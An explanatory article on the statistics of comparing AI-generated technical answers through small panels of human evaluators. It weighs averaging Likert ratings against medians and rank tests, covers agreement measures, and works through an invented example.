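# Likert Ratings and Pairwise Preferences from Small Groups of Evaluators: How to Compare Generated Technical Answers

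## How generated technical answers are rated and compared

Language models now write long answers to technical questions, such as how a function in a large code base works or what a mobile-network standard requires. To find out which of two systems answers such questions better, researchers ask a few experts or paid crowd workers to read the answers and either rate each one on a short numbered scale or pick the better of two. They rely on human judgement because these questions rarely have a single correct wording that could serve as an answer key. Researchers disagree on how to turn the judgements, often only a few dozen, into a claim about the systems.

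Language models also do some of this judging, but researchers still use human panels to check them. In *DeepSpecs* (2025), a paper on a system that answers questions about 5G standards, a language model compared answers in pairs. Domain experts then re-judged 144 of the pairs and agreed with the model in 92.4% of cases. Any weakness in a small human sample like this also weakens the much larger automated evaluation that relies on it.

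### A typical study

Researchers collect questions, put each one to two or more systems, remove anything that would identify the system, and show the answers to evaluators in random order. *CompareDR* (2026), a recent example, covers "deep research" systems, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. Nine systems each wrote one report for each of 40 tasks, for a total of 360 reports. Human evaluators compared pairs of reports on the same task without knowing which system had written which. They chose A, B or a tie, once overall and once for each of five aspects: responsiveness, evidence, reasoning, synthesis and readability.

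The evaluators compared 80 pairs of reports. Nine systems make 36 possible pairs on each task, or 1,440 over the whole set, so this was about one pair in eighteen. Comparing only a fraction of the pairs is normal, because reading two long reports closely takes time and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems.

Hiding the source and shuffling the order both guard against bias. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, point to anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on what one sees first. If one system's answer always appears first, the evaluator's early impression of it can affect their later judgements. They recommend shuffling the labels as well, so that "A" does not always mean the same system. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a paper on research ideas generated by language models, used much the same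 procedure for ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Five participants judged each pair, giving 50 judgements.

A study's total number of evaluators can mislead, because for most purposes the relevant number is how many judged each pair. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), which tests systems on reports that combine text and images, employed twelve experts, but only three of them judged any one pair. *ReportLogic* (2026), a study of the logical quality of research reports, had 25 annotators and also assigned three to each pair.

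### Ratings

A *Likert item* is one question that an evaluator answers on a short ordered scale, usually 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. It is named after the American social psychologist Rensis Likert, who introduced the method in *A technique for the measurement of attitudes* (1932). His respondents chose one of five responses to each statement, from "strongly disapprove" to "strongly approve". Studies of generated answers keep the format but usually ask about quality, with 1 for a poor answer and 5 for an excellent one.

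Strictly speaking, a *Likert scale* is the sum or average of several Likert items that measure the same thing, but researchers often use the term for a single item, such as one 1 to 5 rating. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), a psychiatry study, used six items, with 1 to 5 ratings for accuracy, clarity, completeness, nuance, safety and whether the answer referred the patient to care appropriately. Adding these ratings would give a Likert scale only if they all reflected one underlying quality, and accuracy and clarity can easily differ within the same answer.

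In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) proposed that there are several kinds of measurement and that each supports different statistics. Most later arguments about what kind of number a rating is start from this proposal. Two of his kinds concern ratings. *Ordinal data* are categories with an order but no known distance between them; his example was the hardness of minerals. *Interval data* are numbers whose equal steps stand for equal differences, as with degrees Celsius.

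He tested a statistic by looking at what happens to it when the data are relabelled. Ordinal data can be relabelled with any numbers that keep the order, while interval data can only be multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another, as when Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit. If three evaluators rate one answer 2, 4 and 5, and a rival answer 4, 4 and 4, the rival has the higher mean, 4 against 3.67. Labelling the top category 10 instead of 5 keeps the categories in the same order but raises the first answer's mean to 5.33, above the rival's. The *median*, the middle rating when they are sorted, is 4 for both answers under either labelling. So if a 1 to 5 rating is only ordinal, a comparison of means depends partly on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

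Stevens called means on ordinal scales "illegal" (the quotation marks are his), but granted that using them often "leads to fruitful results" and saw no good purpose in outlawing the practice. He warned that the mean is in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. He also objected to the habit of calculating percentiles, the alternative to means, by interpolating within a category, since that assumes equal spacing. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject Stevens's whole scheme as a guide to analysis.

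Researchers who report a median usually also report the *interquartile range* (IQR), the span of the middle half of the ratings. For the eight ratings 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, the median is 4 and the middle half runs from 3 to 5, so the IQR is 2. A small IQR means that most ratings are close together, whether or not they are right.

### Choices between two answers

A *pairwise preference* is a judgement of which of two answers to the same question is better. A *graded preference* also records how much better, for example on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". A *tie* is a comparison in which the evaluator favours neither answer. In *CompareDR*, seven of the 80 overall verdicts were ties. The automated judge tested in the paper matched 69 of the 80 verdicts but none of the ties.

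Researchers can derive pairwise preferences from rankings or ratings instead of asking for them directly. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts compared three reports at a time. Each ranking of three reports contains three pairs, so 200 such comparisons yielded 600 pairwise judgements. With ratings, researchers can treat the higher-rated answer as the preferred one and equal ratings as a tie. Such a tie is weaker evidence than one an evaluator declares, because someone who gives two answers a 4 may still think one is slightly better, a difference too small for a five-point item to record.

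### Agreement between evaluators

*Percent agreement* is how often two evaluators give the same judgement. It is easy to understand, but chance can inflate it. If two evaluators read none of the answers and each randomly assigned a 4 nine times in ten and a 3 otherwise, they would agree on about 82% of them.

*Chance-corrected agreement* subtracts what chance would give. The usual form is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

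so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Cohen's kappa applies to two evaluators and Fleiss' kappa to larger panels. Krippendorff's alpha also copes with a varying number of evaluators per answer, and it has a version for ordinal ratings that treats a 1 against a 2 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 4.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. Those figures fit a chance agreement of 50%, the rate two people would reach by tossing coins: (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.428. An observed agreement of 88% would give a kappa of (0.88 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.76 if chance agreement were 50%, but (0.88 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 0.70 if it were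 60%.

Chance-corrected agreement depends on how one estimates chance. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares the common choices. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha estimate chance from the labels that evaluators used, while Randolph's kappa treats every label as equally likely. For the two evaluators who read nothing, Fleiss' kappa is about 0, as it should be. Randolph's kappa on a five-point item sets chance at one in five and is about 0.78. A reported "kappa" is therefore hard to interpret unless the report specifies which kappa it used.

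### Why technical answers are hard to judge

The most obvious difficulty in comparing generated technical answers is their length. *ReportLogic* asked annotators to compare two reports aspect by aspect before giving an overall verdict, and paid about $28 per comparison because of the effort involved. Few projects can afford many evaluators per question at that price.

One answer can also be better than another in some aspects and worse in others. On the automated scores in *CompareDR*, the Kimi system scored 7.91 points higher than LongCat in readability but 12.44 points lower in reasoning. An evaluator who must give one overall verdict on two such reports has to decide how much weight to give readability and reasoning, and two careful evaluators may decide differently even if both understood the reports correctly.

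Checking the content also takes expertise. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, had fifteen experts, three for each branch of engineering, label the models' solutions step by step. The experts agreed more on whether the final answer was correct (Fleiss' kappa 0.966) than on the individual steps (0.781). When they later re-labelled some of the same solutions blind, their new labels largely agreed with their earlier ones (Cohen's kappa 0.828). Right and wrong are unusually well defined in these problems, and less so in open questions about design or interpretation.

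An evaluator who cannot check an answer's content, or has no time to, may judge it by how well it reads. The *ConSiDERS* paper reviews psychological research showing that people judge a statement more likely to be true when it is easier to understand, which is a problem when every system writes fluently. Of the 19 papers it sampled from leading medical journals, nine used Likert-type ratings to assess factual correctness and completeness. *ConSiDERS* recommends splitting an answer into single facts and checking each one.

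A single person's ratings are also inconsistent. The same paper cites a study of recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating of an item when asked again, even after a short interval. Ratings of very good and very bad items changed less than ratings of those in between. Similarly, the experts and the automated judge in *DeepSpecs* disagreed mostly on close comparisons. This kind of noise matters most when two systems are nearly equal, which is often the comparison researchers most want to settle.

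### A worked example

The table below gives the results of a small, invented study. Three experts rated the answers of two systems, A and B, to eight technical questions, using a single 1 to 5 Likert item for overall quality. The experts did not know which system had written each answer, and the answers appeared on the screen in random order. The table groups the ratings by system.

| Question | Expert 1: A | Expert 1: B | Expert 2: A | Expert 2: B | Expert 3: A | Expert 3: B |
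|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The same 48 ratings also yield 24 pairwise preferences. An expert who rates one answer higher counts as preferring it, and equal ratings count as a tie.

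Researchers disagree about how to compare A and B using the ratings in the table. Many would average each system's ratings and compare the two means. Others treat the ratings only as ordered categories, so they would report medians with interquartile ranges and use rank-based tests. A statistician who wants to keep the ratings as ordered categories but still estimate the size of the difference might fit an ordered probit model, which treats each rating as one band of an unobserved, continuous judgement of quality. Some researchers would have collected pairwise preferences instead, because they think people choose between two answers more reliably than they rate either one on a scale.

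## The case for averaging Likert ratings

The simplest way to compare the two systems in the worked example is to average each one's 24 ratings. System A has a mean of 4.21 and system B a mean of 3.71, so A leads by half a point, but both medians are 4. The means differ because every rating counts towards a mean, including A's eight 5s. B received no 5s.

### The t-test on the worked example

A lead of half a point could still be due to chance. To check, researchers usually run a *t-test*, which compares the difference between two means with how much that difference would vary by chance. Because each expert in the worked example rated both answers to every question, the right version is the paired t-test, which uses only the 24 differences between A's rating and B's: three of +2, eight of +1, eleven of 0 and two of −1.

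These differences have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation, a measure of their spread around the mean, of 0.834. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 24 gives the standard error, 0.170, which estimates how much the mean difference would vary from one study of this size to the next. Then

t = 0.5 / 0.170 = 2.94.

If the true mean difference were zero, about 0.7% of studies would produce a t at least this far from zero (p ≈ 0.007). Researchers conventionally call p below 0.05 statistically significant, so by this test A's answers get higher ratings than B's. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about 0.15 to 0.85 points. Both the p-value and the interval assume that the 24 judgements are independent, which may not be true when three experts each rate eight questions.

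### Why lopsided ratings cause few false positives

Textbooks derive the t-test for data that follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. Ratings on a five-point item cannot follow one exactly and often do not come close. Jamieson (2004), a critic of routine averaging, gave the examples of a teaching method that most students agree or strongly agree was useful, and a laboratory class that splits students into two groups depending on their interest in basic science.

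The medical education researcher Geoff Norman answered this kind of objection in 2010. He argued that a test on means depends on the *sampling distribution* of the mean, which is the spread of means you would get by repeating the study many times. The sampling distribution approaches a bell curve as the number of ratings grows, whatever the distribution of the individual ratings, with few exceptions.

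How fast this happens depends on how lopsided the ratings are. Skewness measures lopsidedness and is 0 for a bell curve. The skewness of a mean of n independent ratings is the skewness of a single rating divided by √n. If 90% of ratings are 5s and the rest are lower, a single rating might have a skewness of −3.70. The mean of 24 such ratings has a skewness of −0.76, which is still noticeably lopsided. If the ratings are spread more evenly over the five categories and have a skewness of −0.46, the mean of 24 has a skewness of −0.09.

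Comparing two systems further reduces the problem of lopsided ratings. A *false positive*, or Type I error, is a statistically significant result when there is no real difference. If A and B are equally good and their ratings follow the same lopsided distribution, a difference of +1 between them is as likely as −1, so the differences are symmetrical even though the ratings are not.

Norman also drew on simulations going back to the 1930s. In a typical simulation, a researcher draws thousands of pairs of samples from populations with equal means and counts how often the test wrongly reports a difference. At the usual threshold this should happen about 5% of the time, and Norman found that it generally did, even with data that were far from normally distributed. Sullivan and Artino (2013), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, found this evidence compelling and told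 medical educators that they could use such tests on Likert ratings.

### Simulations with five-point items

Much of the older work used smooth, continuous distributions, which a five-point item does not produce. De Winter and Dodou (2010), in *Five-Point Likert Items*, simulated five-point ratings instead. They defined fourteen populations, including one with 90% of ratings in the top category and one with 45% at each end. For each of 98 combinations of populations, they drew 10,000 pairs of samples. They used these to compare the t-test with the Mann-Whitney test, which replaces the ratings with their ranks. The two samples in a pair had either equal sizes (10, 30 or 200 ratings each) or unequal sizes (5 and 20, or 100 and 10).

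When both samples came from the same population, the false-positive rates of the t-test and the Mann-Whitney test were never more than 3 percentage points above the nominal 5%. The worst case was a very lopsided population with samples of 5 and 20, where the rate was 7.4% for the t-test and 7.7% for the Mann-Whitney test. With ten ratings per sample from that population, the t-test's rate was only 0.8%.

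These were independent samples, whereas studies of generated answers usually have the same person rate both systems. Derrick and White, in *Comparing two samples from an individual Likert question*, simulated paired ratings on a five-point item. In the conditions they tabulate, the paired t-test had a false positive rate between 2.2% and 5.5%, even with ten pairs.

They also found that pairing can make a test much more sensitive. In one condition, the two ratings in a pair had a correlation of 0.75, and the typical response to the second item was one category higher. With ten pairs, the paired t-test detected this shift 40% of the time, compared with 8% for a t-test that ignored the pairing. But the gain depends on the correlation. In the worked example, the correlation between A's and B's ratings is about −0.08, so pairing doesn't help, and an unpaired test would give a slightly larger t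 of 3.04.

Very small samples also favour the t-test. Meek, Ozgur and Dunning (2007), in *Comparison of the t vs. Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Test for Likert Scale Data*, generated 27,850 sets of 5, 10 or 15 ratings on five-point and seven-point items. When there was a real difference, the t-test matched or outperformed the signed-rank test, its rank-based counterpart for paired data, in almost every case. With five observations, the signed-rank test cannot reach p < 0.05, because its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

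Both simulations used data that suited the t-test fairly well. Derrick and White created ratings by dividing a normal distribution into categories, and Meek and colleagues used binomial distributions, which have a single peak. Neither study included ratings that split into two groups, as those from Jamieson's students did.

De Winter and Dodou measured false positives with both samples drawn from an identical population. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because two systems can have the same mean rating but quite different spreads, for instance if one is reliably adequate and the other alternates between excellent and poor. Zimmerman, in *Inflation of Type I Error Rates by Unequal Variances*, found that unequal spreads combined with skewed data substantially raise the false-positive rate, even when the samples are the same size. The Mann-Whitney test has the same problem, so this is a reason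 to check the spread of the ratings but not, by itself, to prefer ranks.

### What a number means and how often a test errs

Stevens objected to means because the steps between scale points are unequal, not because of the shape of the data. Collecting a thousand ratings makes the sampling distribution of their mean almost perfectly normal, but it does not make the steps any more equal.

Defenders of averaging reply that a test's validity depends on how often it gives the wrong answer, whereas Stevens's rules concern what a number means. Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, explains that common statistical analyses rarely assume a level of measurement. The t-test requires independent observations and a roughly normal sampling distribution, and an analyst can examine both without knowing whether the steps between ratings are equal. Williams adds that the level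 of measurement can still affect whether those assumptions hold. For example, a five-category item cannot yield normally distributed data.

This reply works well for false positives. If A's and B's ratings follow the same distribution, they still do after someone relabels the top category from 5 to 10, so there is still no difference to detect. A significant result is therefore evidence that the systems' ratings differ, whichever numbers the researcher assigned to the categories.

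The case for averaging is weaker when it comes to the size of the difference. A lead of half a point has a definite meaning only if the steps between ratings are equal, and in some data a different numbering can reverse the order of the two means. In the worked example, A stays ahead of B under any numbering that keeps the categories in order, because A received more 5s and fewer 3s, and neither system received anything lower.

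Sullivan and Artino take a similar position. They accept t-tests on Likert ratings but doubt that the mean describes the ratings well, and question what an average of "rarely and a half" could mean. They would rather see how many ratings fell in each category. In the worked example, A received three 3s, thirteen 4s and eight 5s, and B received seven 3s and seventeen 4s. Unlike the means alone, these counts show that A's lead comes partly from answers that experts thought excellent.

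### Why sums of several items are easier to defend

Carifio and Perla (2008), in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*, make the stronger claim that Likert data can be interval data. They make it for Likert scales in the strict sense, which combine several items, and not for single items. They argue that a scale has properties its items lack, as a molecule has properties its atoms lack, and accuse Stevens's followers of confusing items with scales. They cite studies in which such scales behaved like interval data, and a rule of thumb that a scale should have at least eight reasonably related items.

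Summed ratings are plausibly closer to an evenly spaced scale than single ratings are. Eight five-point items give totals from 8 to 40, or 33 possible values instead of five. If evaluators treat the step from 4 to 5 as large on some items and small on others, these differences partly cancel in the total. They do not cancel if every item has the same distortion, as when an evaluator is reluctant to give any answer a 5.

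This argument does not apply to most studies of generated answers, because they use a single item for each quality. The psychiatry study had six items, but each asked about a different quality. Averaging one item over many experts and questions is no substitute for averaging several items, because every rating still comes from the same item with the same steps. Carifio and Perla themselves write that researchers should analyse a single item only "very rarely".

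That advice may be too strict. De Winter and Dodou cite research in which well-designed single items measured what they were meant to measure as well as longer scales did. Their simulations and those of Derrick and White also concern single items. For researchers who average one item per quality, the error rates from those simulations are better support than Carifio and Perla's arguments about sums.

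### Differences that the t-test misses

A test can also fail by missing a real difference. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. In *Alphas, betas and skewy distributions*, Fayers (2011) replied to Norman that robustness mainly concerns false positives, and that ignoring the shape of the data can severely reduce power. In *Misconceptions Leading to Choosing the t Test Over the Wilcoxon Mann-Whitney Test*, Sawilowsky (2005) had already warned that the t-test "can be decidedly nonrobust" when the populations are not normal.

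One cause is that the t-test divides by the standard deviation, which extreme values increase. Suppose nine experts compare two systems, and six rate A one point higher while three rate them equally. The paired t is 4.0 (p ≈ 0.004). If a tenth expert gives A a 5 and B a 1, the strongest possible vote for A, t falls to 2.74 (p ≈ 0.02). Wisler and Ghosh (2026) prove in *Outliers (typically) cannot cause type I errors in one-sample/paired t-tests* that as a single outlier grows without limit, t approaches 1, which is never significant at the usual threshold. Outliers can also make a result significant, but they found this only under narrow conditions, including a sample of at least 15.

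Ratings on a five-point item can differ by at most four points, which limits how far one extreme rating can shift the average. De Winter and Dodou compared the t-test with the Mann-Whitney test on 98 combinations of rating distributions, and the tests' power differed by more than 10 percentage points for only a few. Some of those few are relevant to comparisons of good systems, whose ratings cluster at the top of the scale. In one combination, 90% of the first system's ratings and 60% of the second's were 5s. With 30 ratings per system, the t-test missed the difference 35% of the time and the Mann-Whitney test missed it 22% of the time.

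One of the largest gaps came from a comparison with 200 ratings per sample, in which the t-test missed the difference 71% of the time and the Mann-Whitney test only 9%. The first population had 40% of its ratings at 5 and 15% at 1, while half of the second population's ratings were 3s. The t-test compares means, and these were close, at 3.70 and 3.54. De Winter and Dodou counted any failure to tell two distributions apart as an error, which is reasonable for some purposes, but a researcher who only wanted to compare averages would not call this one a failure.

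Other simulations differ on how much power t-tests lose when ratings are skewed. De Winter and Dodou describe an earlier study of seven-point medical ratings, most of them heavily skewed, in which the Mann-Whitney test had more power than the t-test in almost every case. They point out that seven categories leave room for longer tails. In contrast, *Investigation Into the Effects of Using Normal Distribution Theory Methodology for Likert Scale Patient Reported Outcome Data* simulated patients' ratings with roughly 40% to 90% in the lowest category. It found acceptable false-positive rates and more power for t-tests than for rank tests, and recommended using t-tests "with few restrictions".

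The t-test found a difference in the worked example, so Fayers's objection does not undermine that result. The objection matters more when a study reports no significant difference between two systems and readers conclude that the systems are equally good. But in small studies, changing the test often helps little. Two of de Winter and Dodou's populations had means of 3.65 and 3.15. With ten ratings per sample, both tests missed this half-point difference 83% of the time. They missed it about 60% of the time with 30 ratings and about 1% of the time with 200.

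## The case for medians, spread and rank tests

Tests on means are mostly reliable, but a half-point lead has no definite size unless the steps between ratings are equal. Some researchers conclude that they should not average ratings at all. Jamieson made this case in *Likert scales*, a two-page commentary for medical educators. People who answer a Likert item choose between phrases, which the numbers only represent, and nobody knows whether the distance from "agree" to "strongly agree" equals the distance between any other two neighbouring categories. She cited a paper on statistics in plastic surgery for the point that the average of "fair" and "good" is not "fair-and-a-half". She therefore advised reporting the median or the *mode* (the most common rating), together with the percentage of ratings in each category, and using tests that do not need interval data.

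Jamieson objected to researchers treating ratings as interval data without saying why, though she didn't rule the practice out. She wanted them to decide how to treat ratings when they designed a study and defend that choice when they published it. She also relayed a simple check, which is to ask "3 what?" of anyone who treats a rating of 3 as a measurement. *Likert is Pronounced "LICK-urt" not "LIE-kurt" and the Data are Ordinal* (2016) is stricter. It prefers the mode to the mean and would restrict all analysis of such data to non-parametric methods, which include the rank-based tests.

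Stevens's relabelling argument supports using the median. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) gives 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 as labels that would serve as well as 1 to 5. With those labels, system A's mean in the worked example rises to 23.2 and B's to 13.4. A's lead grows from an eighth of the distance between the bottom and top labels to about a quarter. Both systems' median ratings stay in the fourth category, whatever its label.

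### Medians and counts in the worked example

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Ratings of 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Ratings of 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Median | 4 | 4 |
| Mode | 4 | 4 |
| Middle half of the ratings | 4 to 5 | 3 to 4 |

The medians and modes are identical, so a reader who saw only these would think the systems equally good. The median paired difference is also 0, even though A wins 11 of the 24 comparisons and B wins 2, because the other 11 are ties and fall in the middle when the differences are sorted.

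A median depends only on the middle of the sorted ratings, so when most ratings are 4s, a system can improve considerably without changing its median. Five more of A's 4s would have to become 5s before its median reached 5. A median can also shift when only one or two ratings change. In the sorted list of 24 differences, the twelfth and thirteenth are both 0 and the fourteenth is +1. If one of the ties had been a one-point win for A, the median difference would be 0.5, and if two had been, it would be 1. On a five-point item, equal medians are therefore weak evidence that two systems are equal, and a one-point gap between medians may depend on one or two ratings.

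The interquartile ranges do separate the systems, but only if the researcher reports their endpoints. One range runs from 4 to 5 and the other from 3 to 4, so reporting "median 4, IQR 1" for each system would hide the difference.

The counts are more useful than either. Wherever you draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers, A has at least as many ratings above it as B. This finding is purely ordinal and stronger than anything the medians can support. Jamieson mentions percentages only briefly, but they are probably the best part of her advice for a study of this size.

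### Half-point and interpolated medians

With an even number of ratings, the two middle ratings can differ, and the median is by convention their average. Expert 3 gave system B four 3s and four 4s, so the median is 3.5. But averaging two categories is how "fair-and-a-half" arises. With Syiem and Velloso's labels, which replace 3 and 4 with 7 and 16, the median would be 11.5. A researcher who takes the ordinal view seriously should report only that the median lies between 3 and 4.

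Universities that collect student ratings of teaching often go further and use an *interpolated median*, which can take values between the half points. Borello and Scott (2015), in *On the Calculation of eSET Median Scores*, describe the practice at Oregon State University, where an ordinary median might come out as 5.0, 5.5 or 6.0 and the university's version as 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and so on. The University of Washington gives the formula as

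interpolated median = L + w × (N/2 − c) / f,

where L is the lower limit of the category that contains the median (3.5 for a rating of 4), w is the width of that category (here 1), N is the number of ratings, c is the number of ratings below the category and f is the number in it. For system A this is 3.5 + (12 − 3)/13 = 4.19, and for system B it is 3.5 + (12 − 7)/17 = 3.79.

In Seattle Pacific University's *interpolated median explanation*, an interpolated median between 4.0 and 4.5 means that the ordinary median is 4 and more ratings were above 4 than below it. Its example compares two classes of 20 students. In one, nine students strongly agreed with a statement and ten agreed. In the other, one strongly agreed and ten agreed. Both ordinary medians are 4, but the interpolated medians are 4.4 and 3.6.

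The interpolated median recovers the information that the ordinary median discards by treating the 4s as spread evenly between 3.5 and 4.5, but Stevens objected to this kind of interpolation. A's and B's interpolated medians are also close to their means of 4.21 and 3.71. The interpolated median has the advantage over the mean of ignoring how far away the extreme ratings are (changing A's three 3s to 1s would leave it at 4.19). But it still assumes distances between categories, so researchers who use it have little basis for criticising others who make that assumption.

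### Spread across questions and across evaluators

An IQR needs more ratings than a single answer usually gets. The three experts rated A's answer to question 2 as 3, 4 and 5. One common rule takes the medians of the ratings below and above the middle one, which gives quartiles of 3 and 5 and an IQR of 2. R, a widely used statistics program, offers nine rules, and its default interpolates to get quartiles of 3.5 and 4.5 and an IQR of 1. The choice of rule rarely matters with hundreds of ratings, but with three or four it can halve or double the IQR. Printing the ratings themselves is simpler and more informative.

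Pooling all the ratings of a system solves the problem of having too few, but the pooled IQR doesn't separate differences between answers from differences between experts. Suppose three experts each rate nine answers, and together they give nine 3s, nine 4s and nine 5s. The median is 4 and the IQR runs from 3 to 5. The experts may have agreed completely that three answers were mediocre, three good and three excellent, in which case the system is uneven. Or one expert may have given every answer a 3, another a 4 and the third a 5, in which case the ratings don't show whether the system is uneven.

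The worked example is closer to the second case than it appears from the table of counts. Expert 3 gave six of A's eight 5s. Experts 1 and 2 each gave both systems a median rating of 4, whereas Expert 3 gave A a median of 5 and B a median of 3.5. Much of the spread in A's ratings therefore comes from one expert. If we instead take the median of the three experts' ratings on each question, A is ahead on questions 3, 6 and 7, and the systems are tied on the other five. A study this small should report both breakdowns, since they fit in a few lines.

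In *The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications*, Abeysinghe and Circi reported medians separately for each evaluator. One expert and one novice rated a chatbot's answers to questions about education reports from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria. On questions that asked the chatbot to recall facts, the expert's median for correctness was 2 and the novice's was 5. Krippendorff's alpha for correctness was only 0.12. Pooling the ratings would have concealed this disagreement. But the paper gives no measure of spread with the medians, so readers cannot tell how consistent each person was. The expert's median for correctness on another type of question was 3.5, which could mean that the two middle ratings were a 3 and a 4, or a 2 and a 5.

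### An interval for the median

Researchers usually want to know what experts in general would think of an answer, not just the three they hired. They can use a simple calculation to find how precisely a few ratings estimate the median of a larger population, without assuming that the steps on the scale are equal or that the ratings follow a bell curve.

Call the population median m. By definition, at least half the population would give a rating of m or higher, so a randomly chosen expert gives a rating below m with probability at most 1/2. The same holds for a rating above m. The range from the lowest rating to the highest misses m only if all n ratings are below m or all n are above it. If the experts judge independently, each of these outcomes has a probability of at most (1/2)^n. Therefore

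P(lowest rating ≤ m ≤ highest rating) ≥ 1 − 2 × (1/2)^n.

For three ratings this is 75%, for four 87.5%, for five 93.8% and for six 96.9%.

Penn State's *19.1*, a page from its online statistics course, reaches the figure for five observations by adding up the chances that one, two, three or four of them fall below the median. It also shows that the narrower interval from the second-lowest observation to the second-highest covers the median only 62.5% of the time. The course advises choosing the interval before collecting the data, since picking the most convenient one afterwards defeats the purpose.

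Penn State assumes a continuous measurement, but the result also holds for ratings. *Inference for Median and a Generalization of HulC* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2024) proves it for any distribution, including those with many equal observations, provided the observations are independent and share a median. The paper credits the method to Henry Scheffé and John Tukey. It also shows that a 95% interval of this kind needs at least log₂(2/0.05) ≈ 5.3 observations, so six in practice. With fewer, the procedure returns the entire number line, which for a five-point item means the full range from 1 to 5.

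For A's answer to question 2, then, the three ratings give a 75% confidence interval of 3 to 5 for the population median. All three experts gave A's answer to question 8 a 4, which shrinks the interval to a single category, but the confidence level is still only 75%. Even unanimous ratings can miss the population median. If 55% of all experts would rate an answer 3 and 45% would rate it 4, the population median is 3, but three randomly chosen experts will all give it a 4 about 9% of the time.

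With more ratings, the interval can leave out the extremes. For 24 independent ratings, the range from the seventh-lowest to the seventh-highest covers the median with at least 97.7% probability. In the worked example, that range is 4 to 5 for A, 3 to 4 for B, and 0 to 1 for the paired differences. The 97.7% is too high here because the 24 ratings came from only three people.

Even on the generous figure, the interval for the median difference includes 0. The median difference is above 0 only if A wins more than half of all comparisons, including ties in the total, and A won 46% of them. The interval therefore doesn't show that A's 11 wins against 2 losses could easily be luck. The simplest rank-based test is used to check that separately, by testing whether A wins more often than it loses.

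### Which rank tests avoid assuming distances

Jamieson's examples of suitable tests include the Mann-Whitney test, which compares separate groups. When the same experts rate both systems, researchers need a test for paired data, such as the *sign test*, which uses only the direction of each difference and drops ties. In the worked example this leaves 13 comparisons, which split 11 to 2. If each were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 2.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.022).

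The *Friedman test* extends the idea to three or more systems. It ranks the systems within each block (for example, one expert's ratings of all the answers to one question) and then compares the systems' total ranks. The test uses only the order of the ratings within a block. In Syiem and Velloso's example, ratings of 7, 1 and 2 and ratings of 5, 1 and 2 both become the ranks 3, 1 and 2. With two systems, the ranks show only which system was rated higher in each block, so the Friedman test uses the same information as the sign test.

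The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* starts by subtracting one rating from the other, although many researchers regard it as the natural choice for ordinal data. It then ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive differences and those of the negative ones. Ten of the non-zero differences in the worked example are one point, so they share the average of ranks 1 to 10, which is 5.5. The three two-point differences share rank 12. The ranks add up to 80 for A's wins and 11 for B's, which gives p ≈ 0.014.

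The subtraction is where distances enter. An expert who gives A a 5 and B a 3 has certainly separated them by more than one who gives A a 5 and B a 4, whatever the labels. But the test also treats a 4 against a 3 as exactly as large as a 5 against a 4, and order alone cannot tell us that. Changing the labels while keeping their order shows how much depends on it:

| Test | Labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Labels 1, 2, 7, 16, 41 | Labels 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 |
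|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.041 |
| Signed-rank test | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.034 |
| Sign test | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

These p-values treat the 24 comparisons as independent. None of the relabellings changes whether the result is significant at the usual threshold, but the signed-rank test's p-value varies by a factor of almost nine, compared with about 14 for the t-test. Switching from the t-test to the signed-rank test because ratings are ordinal therefore reduces the sensitivity to relabelling but does not remove it.

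Statisticians have long known this, but researchers get inconsistent advice. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation. Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales* (2021), on search engine evaluation, lists the sign and Friedman tests as needing only ordinal data and the signed-rank test as needing interval data. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, reviewed 25 statistics textbooks and found several with decision charts that recommend the signed-rank test for ordinal data. One of the 25 argues instead that if the differences can be ranked, the original scores must be interval data. Another requires an "ordered metric" scale, which lies between ordinal and interval. In the human-computer interaction papers that Syiem and Velloso surveyed, the signed-rank test was the most common follow-up to a Friedman test, so researchers often reintroduced an assumption they had avoided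 by using the Friedman test.

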